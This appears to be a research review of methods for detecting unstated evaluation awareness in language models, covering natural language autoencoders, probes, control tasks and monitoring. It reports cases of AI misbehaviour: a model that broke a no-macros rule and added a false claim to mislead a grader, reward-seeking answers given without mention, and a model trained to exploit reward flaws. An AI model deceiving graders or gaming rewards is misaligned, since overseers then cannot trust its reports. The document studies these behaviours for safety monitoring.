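The verbaliser's training does not guarantee that it will mention evaluation awareness. If a model stores evaluation awareness along a direction that accounts for 0.5% of the variance in its activations, leaving it out of every description would lower the fraction of variance explained (FVE) by only 0.005. A probe trained to detect evaluation awareness would not have this problem, because ignoring that direction would raise its training loss.

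### Suspicions that Claude did not write down

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer named Kyle after learning that he will shut it down and that he is having an affair. In a transcript that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him, and its reasoning never mentioned a test. But the NLA's descriptions of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

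Nobody can observe what the model believes, so a single transcript can't show whether such a description is right. The researchers instead changed conditions that should make a model more or less suspicious and checked whether the descriptions changed accordingly. For each transcript, they generated descriptions of the activations at 50 random tokens in the model's responses. A second model judged each description, and the researchers counted a transcript as aware if at least one description indicated awareness. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge on 97% of them.

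They first compared tests with real use. The measured rate of awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never stated any suspicion. In real coding sessions the rate was 4% (two of 50), and both sessions were conversations about designing evaluations. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, cites two other rates from Anthropic: 26% of problems on SWE-bench Verified, a software repair benchmark, and under 1% of real conversations on claude.ai.

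The 5% cut-off is based on too few coding sessions to be precise. With two positives out of 50, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.5% to 14%. A rate of 26% is clearly above the true rate, but a rate just over 5% might not be.

The researchers then steered Opus 4.6 along the difference in activations between a prompt stating that the model is being tested and a matched control. On all six evaluations they tried, steering towards awareness raised its measured rate and steering away lowered it. This held even on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions on which the model stated no suspicion of being tested. The result fits a largely linear representation, because adding a vector was enough to change the output of the non-linear verbaliser. But the researchers added the vector at every layer, so it was probably present in the activations that the verbaliser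 read. The verbaliser may have described the added vector, whether or not the model's belief had changed.

Finally, Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. The measured rate was the same or lower on all eleven, although several differences were within noise. One GPQA problem became a casual message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The rewriting removed the lettered answers as well as the impression of a test, so the NLA could have been responding to the format, the same ambiguity that Devbunova found in linear probes.

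*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) accepts that these experiments show that some internal state tracks the difference between evaluation and deployment. That state could be a suspicion of being tested, but it could also be recognition of a familiar kind of question. The researchers found it hard to design a judge that separates the two, and some of their examples show why:

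| Evaluation | Description counted as awareness | Description not counted |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail scenario | "this is a safety evaluation context" | An AI assistant from about 2024 considers which tools and data it can use |
| SWE-bench Verified | The text fits the format of SWE-bench tasks | Methodical analysis of code from two software projects, Django and Sentry |
| GPQA | "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" | The format of a chemistry exam in India, probably from 2023 |

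The descriptions counted as awareness distinguish between a safety test, a coding benchmark and a science benchmark, which a single score couldn't do. But "GPQA-style question" may describe only what the text looks like. A model could recognise that style without believing it is being tested, just as a student can recognise an exam question in their homework.

The measured rates also don't show how strongly or how often a model suspects a test. If suspicion is present during only 1% of a long response, a sample of 50 random tokens will miss it about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). On the blackmail test, fewer transcripts showed awareness in the NLA's descriptions than in the model's own words. The researchers attribute this partly to sampling so few tokens, but that can't be the whole explanation, because descriptions of tokens right next to the stated suspicion didn't mention it either.

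Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not run a linear probe on the same transcripts, and they acknowledge that probes might pass the same checks. Their results therefore don't show that a non-linear method detects evaluation awareness better than a linear one.

### Suspicion of a grader

NLAs have also revealed unstated reasoning about graders. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros (small automated scripts). It used one anyway and added a line to its code declaring that it hadn't. According to the NLA's descriptions, the model meant the line to mislead a grader, though its visible output didn't mention this.

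Another experiment tested whether such a representation affects behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt showing that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The NLA's descriptions of the model's activations referred to both the reward and a suspected alignment evaluation.

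The researchers then edited the descriptions at one token so that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and used the difference between the two vectors for steering:

Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description),

where R is the reconstructor. Adding a multiple of Δ at that token made odd answers more common than adding a random vector did. This is causal evidence about the reward, though not about the suspicion of an evaluation, which the researchers didn't edit. The behaviour is also fragile, and they couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

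The intervention is ordinary linear steering, although the vector came from a non-linear method. The same procedure could turn a sentence about a particular kind of test into a direction without contrastive prompts.

### False details that fit the theme

NLAs often confabulate, or state things that are false. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about details, and that false claims usually had some connection to the text. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant as training continued.

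True claims recurred more often than false ones in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, so recurrence may help identify false claims. Deleting a true claim also damaged the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but this difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. All these checks apply to claims about the text, and no one can check claims about the model's internal state in the same way.

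This weakness could inflate the counts of evaluation awareness. A verbaliser that turns "Korean records" into a named chronicle could also turn "difficult chemistry question" into "GPQA". The theme would be right, but the transcript would count as aware because of an invented detail. Real homework questions from users would be a better control for this error than private chats and coding sessions, few of which resemble exam questions. Counting a transcript as aware on the basis of one description in 50 also conflicts with the researchers' own advice to trust claims that recur.

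### Tests on an open-weight model

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B and tested them on tasks with known answers. Mossing works at Anthropic and helped develop the original method, so these tests are not independent of the company. Several of the tests involve information that a model holds but doesn't output, though none concerns evaluation awareness.

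In one test, Qwen3-8B had to infer a blogger's age, a book's period or an essay writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question, it answered more accurately from the NLA's descriptions than from the text itself. This is encouraging for the study of unverbalised awareness, because the descriptions revealed information that the model didn't report when asked.

A test of whether an NLA could reveal the cause of an error was less encouraging. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct answer, followed by one with the square beside a wrong answer. When Qwen got the last question wrong, a judge had to decide from the NLA's description whether the square had caused the error. Performance stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training rounds, and changes to the NLA's design didn't help. Bazzani and Mossing also cite work by Karvonen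 and colleagues, in which NLAs gave no advantage over reading the transcript alone for predicting whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Similarly, an NLA might reveal that a model suspected it was being tested without showing whether the suspicion changed its behaviour.

Better reconstruction doesn't always make the descriptions more useful. With longer training, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions revealed less about how Qwen solved mathematics problems and about when books were written. An NLA can reconstruct an activation by quoting the text that produced it, but an auditor learns nothing new from the quotation.

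Bazzani and Mossing reduced confabulation by adding 50 rounds in which a judge rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, but using the judge throughout training made the descriptions vague. The judge ignored claims about the model's inner state because it couldn't check them, so the added reward does not directly improve statements such as "the model suspects a test".

An NLA's output also depends on which layer it reads. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used for their main evaluations read a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, whereas the best evaluation-awareness probes of Nguyen and colleagues read layers less than a third of the way through. In a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in its reward system, text from an NLA just before the midpoint described the general idea of exploiting such flaws, while text from one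 at two-thirds depth mentioned only particular flaws. Bazzani and Mossing's improved NLA reads activations from 28 layers at once, so it is less likely to miss a signal that is strong only in early layers.

### Other ways to read activations in words

An NLA generates about 500 tokens to describe each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens. A linear probe needs only one dot product per token. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) studies how to choose which tokens to describe, and its test material includes specially written cases of evaluation awareness. Bazzani and Mossing instead average activations over a window before describing them. When Qwen had invented facts, widening the window up to the length of the invented passage revealed more about them. Wider windows revealed less about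 a secret word when the information about it was concentrated at one token.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes another kind of reader, the activation oracle, which is a lightly fine-tuned copy of the model that answers a question about activations in its prompt. A researcher could ask it directly whether the model is aware of being evaluated. But that question is leading, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings changed their oracles' scores by up to 10%.

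In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, Feng (2026) trained a model to write example texts whose activations point in a given direction. Anyone can check these texts by running them through the original model, which isn't possible with an NLA's claims. The method recovered unseen activations better than an NLA did and identified the concepts behind steering vectors about as well. It might show whether an evaluation-awareness probe's direction responds to suspicion or only to multiple-choice questions.

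Linear methods can also produce open-ended readings. Anthropic's Jacobian lens uses a single linear map for each layer to find words for the concepts that a model represents at an intermediate layer. So if an NLA revealed a kind of suspicion that a test/deployment probe missed, the reason might be the NLA's larger vocabulary rather than non-linearity in how the model stores the suspicion.

### Use in monitoring

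Anthropic already uses these methods in its safety work. Bazzani and Mossing report that researchers used NLAs during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 to find cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its output mentioned. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey wrote that tools for translating activations into text were becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production. Lindsey expects these monitors to matter more as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at reasoning this way than earlier Claude models. But the team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

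## What a non-linear probe's success would show

If someone ran the missing comparison and a neural network probe beat a well-fitted linear probe on evaluation awareness, there would be two possible explanations. The language model may represent the difference between tests and real use in a form that no weighted sum of its activations can recover. Or it may represent only clues, such as an implausible date and an invented company name, and the probe may combine them into a distinction that the model itself doesn't represent. The main objection to non-linear probes is that the second explanation becomes more plausible the more a probe can compute.

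Probes for grammar show how this can happen. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to label parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", a neural-network probe often labelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun when the correct label was singular. A linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the neural-network probe detected signs of a plural and signs of a proper noun separately and combined them itself.

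### Random labels as a control

To measure how much a probe can learn by itself, Hewitt and Liang use a control task. They give each distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, and the word keeps that tag wherever it occurs. A probe can predict these tags only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones:

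| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network beats the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones, so its small lead on the real tags may come only from its greater capacity. Shrinking the network to 10 hidden units restored much of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the usual remedy at the time but did not reliably help.

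A probe's gain in accuracy may be real even if its selectivity is low. In a harder task, the probe had to find the word on which each word grammatically depends. A neural network reached 92.3%, and a probe that multiplies the activations of the two words reached 89.0%. But the network scored higher, 93.0%, on the random version of the task. After Hewitt and Liang tuned all the probes for selectivity, a neural network was still the most accurate. They infer that the simpler probe cannot extract some information about syntax.

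A control task for evaluation awareness would have to assign its random labels according to something that recurs across prompts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a control task simply as random labels for the inputs. That works for words, which recur, but a prompt usually occurs only once in a dataset, so a probe can't use its random label to predict the labels of held-out prompts. Every probe would score about 0.5 on those prompts, whatever its capacity.

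*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a chain of thought lead to success when researchers patch them into a model's computation. Activations from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting position alone, and the paper designs its controls around this known shortcut. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. The real probes' AUROC exceeded that of the second control by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

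The obvious shortcut for an evaluation-awareness probe is to recognise the prompt's source. Giving each source a random label would show how well a probe can do this way. Shuffling labels within a source would be more informative, but it requires sources that contain both labels. It would change nothing in MMLU, which contains only tests, or ShareGPT, which contains only deployment prompts. The section-sign model that Donnelly and colleagues trained is more suitable because it marks some WildChat prompts and not others. Noël's content-free directions are a related control for difference-of-means probes.

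*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes what a control task measures. Its method reads a property by prompting the language model. It reached 74.5% accuracy on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. By selectivity, the gap between these accuracies, it would be the worst probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations contain nothing about a random task. Activations identify the word, which alone determines the random tag.

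### The cost of describing the labels

Accuracy doesn't show how many examples or how complicated a rule a probe needed. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this by imagining that Alice and Bob both have the activations but only Alice has the labels. Alice must send the labels to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that gives label yᵢ the probability p(yᵢ | hᵢ), the labels cost

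−Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)

bits, so good predictions make a short message. But Bob doesn't start with the trained probe, so the message must also pay for that. One way is to add the cost of sending the probe's weights. Another is to send the labels in blocks. After each block, Alice and Bob train the same probe on all the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next block. A probe that needs many examples makes the early blocks expensive.

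The table uses invented probabilities to show how this might work for the 400 labels in SAD stages_oversight:

| Block | Linear probe: probability of correct label | Bits | Neural network: probability of correct label | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 labels | 0.50 | 50.0 | 0.50 | 50.0 |
| Next 50 | 0.70 | 25.7 | 0.50 | 50.0 |
| Next 100 | 0.75 | 41.5 | 0.60 | 73.7 |
| Last 200 | 0.80 | 64.4 | 0.85 | 46.9 |
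| Total | | 181.6 | | 220.6 |

The network predicts the last block better than the linear probe does, but its total message is longer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the classical rule of preferring the class of models with the shorter code. By that rule, the linear probe is preferable here, though more data could change the ranking. If both probes kept their final accuracy, the network's total message would become the shorter one after about 450 more labels.

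On ELMo, description length distinguished real tags from random ones even where accuracy did not. At the layer that represents words without their context, a neural-network probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the random tags took 267,000 bits to encode and the real ones only 163,000. At the next layer, the probe reached 91.9% accuracy on random tags and 97.5% on real ones, with code lengths of 470,000 and 85,000 bits. Voita and Titov found that these comparisons held across probe sizes, so they did not depend on tuning the probe. However, a short code shows only that the labels follow an easy pattern, which may be a shortcut such as format.

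### The argument for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple probes. They take the purpose of probing to be estimating how much information an activation h contains about a label Y. Any probe gives a lower bound on this:

I(Y; h) ≥ H(Y) − (the probe's average cost per label, in bits),

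where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before one sees the activation. With equal numbers of tests and deployment prompts, H(Y) is 1 bit. If a linear probe costs 0.7 bits per label on average, the activations contain at least 0.3 bits about the label. If a neural network costs 0.6, they contain at least 0.4. Both statements are true, but the second is closer to the real value, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend the best probe available. They see no difference between learning a task and finding the information for it in the activations. They also ask why selectivity should penalise memorisation, since knowing a language involves a good deal of it.

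Pimentel and colleagues point out that a model computes its activations from the text, so the activations can't contain more information about the label than the text does. If different texts always produce different activations, the activations contain exactly as much. A perfect probe would therefore measure how clearly the prompts reveal the label, and would give the same result for every such model, including an untrained one. On SAD, Noël has already shown with a word-counting classifier that the prompts reveal the label almost completely. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should study how easily a probe can extract information, though they admit that ease is hard to define.

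"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" compared the activations of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, with simple word vectors that ignore context. BERT's activations gave at most 12% more information about grammatical dependencies than the word vectors did, and they improved on the word vectors for parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. A similar baseline for evaluation awareness would be a neural network trained on word counts. If this baseline did as well as the same kind of network trained on activations, the success of the activation probe would be little evidence about what the model represents.

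As a control, Hewitt and Liang change the labels, while Pimentel and colleagues change the representations. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that the two approaches are equivalent if the control is random.

### Linear probes can also fit noise

Linear probes need controls too. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted how many labellings of N points in d dimensions a flat boundary through the origin can produce. If no d of the points are linearly dependent, the number is

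C(N, d) = 2 · Σ_{k=0…d−1} binom(N − 1, k),

where binom(N − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from N − 1.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves the formula by adding one point at a time. If a boundary that fits the old labels can pass through the new point, a slight tilt puts that point on either side, so the old labelling gives two new ones. Otherwise it gives one. Requiring the boundary to pass through a given point removes one dimension of freedom, so

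C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1).

When N = 2d, the sum covers half of the terms from k = 0 to N − 1. The terms are symmetric, so C(N, d) is half of all 2^N labellings. The probability that a flat boundary can separate 8,192 randomly labelled points in 4,096 dimensions is therefore exactly one half. Around this number the probability drops sharply, from above 99.9% at 7,900 points to below 0.1% at 8,500.

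Cover's count also applies to quadratic probes, because their score is a weighted sum of coordinates and products of coordinates. In 4,096 dimensions, a full quadratic has 8,394,753 coefficients, including the constant, so it has even odds of fitting random labels on about 16.8 million points. A quadratic probe can therefore fit far more noise than a linear one, but a linear probe can already fit random labels on datasets much larger than the training sets for evaluation awareness.

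Cover also considered new points. A new point is ambiguous if some boundaries that fit the training labels put it on one side and others put it on the other. With random labels and many dimensions, nearly every new point is ambiguous until there are more than two training examples per dimension. With four per dimension, or 16,384 examples here, about a third are still ambiguous. Real labels follow patterns, and a good training method selects a sensible boundary from those that fit. A probe can therefore generalise from much less data, but we can only tell whether it has by testing it on held-out prompts.

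### How Othello's labels misled researchers

A non-linear probe can pass good controls and still mislead researchers about how a model represents something. In the original work on OthelloGPT, *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), linear probes for whether a square was black, white or empty never had an error rate below 20%, while neural-network probes reached 1.7%. Li and colleagues also tested the probes on an untrained copy of the model, to check whether the neural-network probes could compute the board from the moves by themselves. Their best error rate there was 25.4%, hardly better than the linear probes' 26.7%, so the low error on the trained model depended on what the model had learned.

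They then changed the model's moves by editing its activations, and concluded that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way". Both checks were sensible, but neither tested the choice of labels. When Nanda and colleagues replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", a linear probe was enough to read the board state. They also found that some attention heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which independently supports these labels.

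Nanda and colleagues call the danger "projecting our preconceptions". They imagine a model of physics in which one neuron's value is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance non-linearly, but it represents squared distance linearly, and squared distance is the quantity in Newton's law of gravitation. Which description seems natural depends on the computation you have in mind.

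Researchers could make the same mistake with "test" and "deployment". Imagine a dataset in which half the prompts contain a claim that they are tests, half contain a claim that they are real use, and half the claims in each group are false. The model might represent which claim a prompt contains and whether that claim is credible. The tests are then the prompts with a credible claim to be a test and those with a false claim to be real use. If each signal is coded as +1 or −1, the label is their product, which a linear probe can't read even though the model represents both signals linearly.

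We could detect this by training one linear probe on the prompts that claim to be tests and another on those that claim to be real. Both would work, but their directions would be opposite. In Othello, a linear probe trained only on black's turns could likewise read the colours. Researchers who find a non-linear gain should therefore look for a variable that splits the data this way. They would also need independent evidence for the new labels, because anyone who tries enough splits will find one that helps by chance.

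### Detecting awareness and explaining it

How much these objections matter depends on what the probe is for. A monitor for cyberattack requests has to determine whether a prompt contains one. If a neural network probe does this reliably for new formats and sources, its operators don't need to know whether the language model or the probe combined the clues. For this purpose, it makes sense to use whichever probe works best.

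Detecting evaluation awareness is more complicated, because developers already know which of their prompts are tests and want to know whether the model can tell. A probe that combines clues the model has not combined would report awareness the model doesn't have, so it could score better on SAD's labels and still be a worse monitor. Accuracy on new formats is therefore enough only if the labels record how the model responded, as the section sign does.

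A probe could predict the section sign from something that merely accompanies the model's suspicion, so explaining how the model represents evaluation awareness also requires an intervention.

### Editing activations with a non-linear probe

A non-linear probe has no single direction for steering, because the direction that raises its score fastest depends on the activation h. For a quadratic probe with score b + w·h + hᵀWh, that direction is the gradient, w + (W + Wᵀ)h, which varies with h unless W + Wᵀ is zero.

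Li and colleagues therefore calculated a separate edit for each activation. They kept the probe fixed and moved the activation in small steps towards one that would make the probe report a chosen board B′:

h′ = h − α · ∂L(p(h), B′)/∂h

Here p(h) is the probe's prediction, L measures how far that prediction is from B′, and α is the step size. They edited the latest move's activation at a middle layer and again at every later layer, because the later layers would otherwise bring back information about the old board.

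On positions that can occur in legal play, these edits worked about as well as the linear ones Nanda and colleagues tried later. They also worked on 1,000 positions that can't occur, where they reduced the average number of errors in the model's predicted moves from 2.59 to 0.06. This is especially good evidence that the model uses its representation of the board, since it can't have memorised moves for positions that weren't in its training data.

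Gradient edits can be hard to interpret when the feature is a product. Suppose a probe's score is xy, the activation is at (1, 1), and we want to make the score negative, so that x and y have opposite signs. Each step reduces x and y equally, so the activation moves towards (0, 0) and the score never becomes negative. Starting from (1, 0.8), the same procedure makes y negative, and from (0.8, 1) it makes x negative. If x represents what a prompt claims and y represents whether the claim is credible, the first edit changes the claim's credibility and the second changes the claim itself, but the probe gives both results the same label.

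The procedure can also find small changes that alter the probe's output without affecting anything the language model uses. A change in the probe's output is therefore no evidence that an edit worked, so researchers have to check the model's behaviour, as Li and colleagues did. In the type-hint model, an edit would be evidence that the representation is non-linear only if it did something that linear steering can't.

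### When a flexible map supplies the result

Researchers can also intervene through an invertible non-linear map φ, which rewrites an activation in new coordinates. They run the model on a test prompt and an ordinary prompt and apply φ to both activations. They then replace a few of the test prompt's new coordinates with the ordinary prompt's, apply φ⁻¹ to return to the original coordinates, and let the model continue from the edited activation. If the swapped coordinates represent evaluation awareness, the model should now treat the test as real use.

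Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show that such evidence is too easy to obtain. Researchers usually train φ until the swaps have the effect that their hypothesis predicts. Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any invertible function, some φ will make almost any network appear to follow any algorithm that solves its task. The proof makes these assumptions:

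- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network gives the correct outputs for the task.

Roughly, the proof works because each activation identifies its input. A sufficiently complicated φ can therefore compute what the algorithm would output after a swap and supply an activation that produces that output.

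Their experiments went further than the theorem, because non-linear maps also succeeded on networks that can't do the task. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name, and the hypothesis was that the model records the order in which the names occur. In Pythia models with random weights, swaps through a non-linear map had the predicted effect essentially every time. A linear map came close only in the fully trained model, and its success improved roughly as the model's performance did.

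This makes the linear map seem more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify that intuition formally. A linear map also sometimes did better than the network itself, so it may have supplied part of the solution. They advise restricting φ to linear functions if there is reason to think the feature is linear, but whether evaluation awareness is linear is the question in dispute. Without such a reason, researchers have to balance the map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no agreed principle for doing so.

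Testing on new material helps. The non-linear map failed when the test sentences contained different names from the training sentences. A map for evaluation awareness should work on framings and sources that were not in its training data. The edits by Li and colleagues are less open to this objection, because they trained their probe only to predict the board, not to change the model's moves.

Researchers could also train φ in the same way on an earlier version of the type-hint model, from before it was trained to connect evaluation with type hints. If the swaps still switched type hints on and off in that version, the connection would come from φ.
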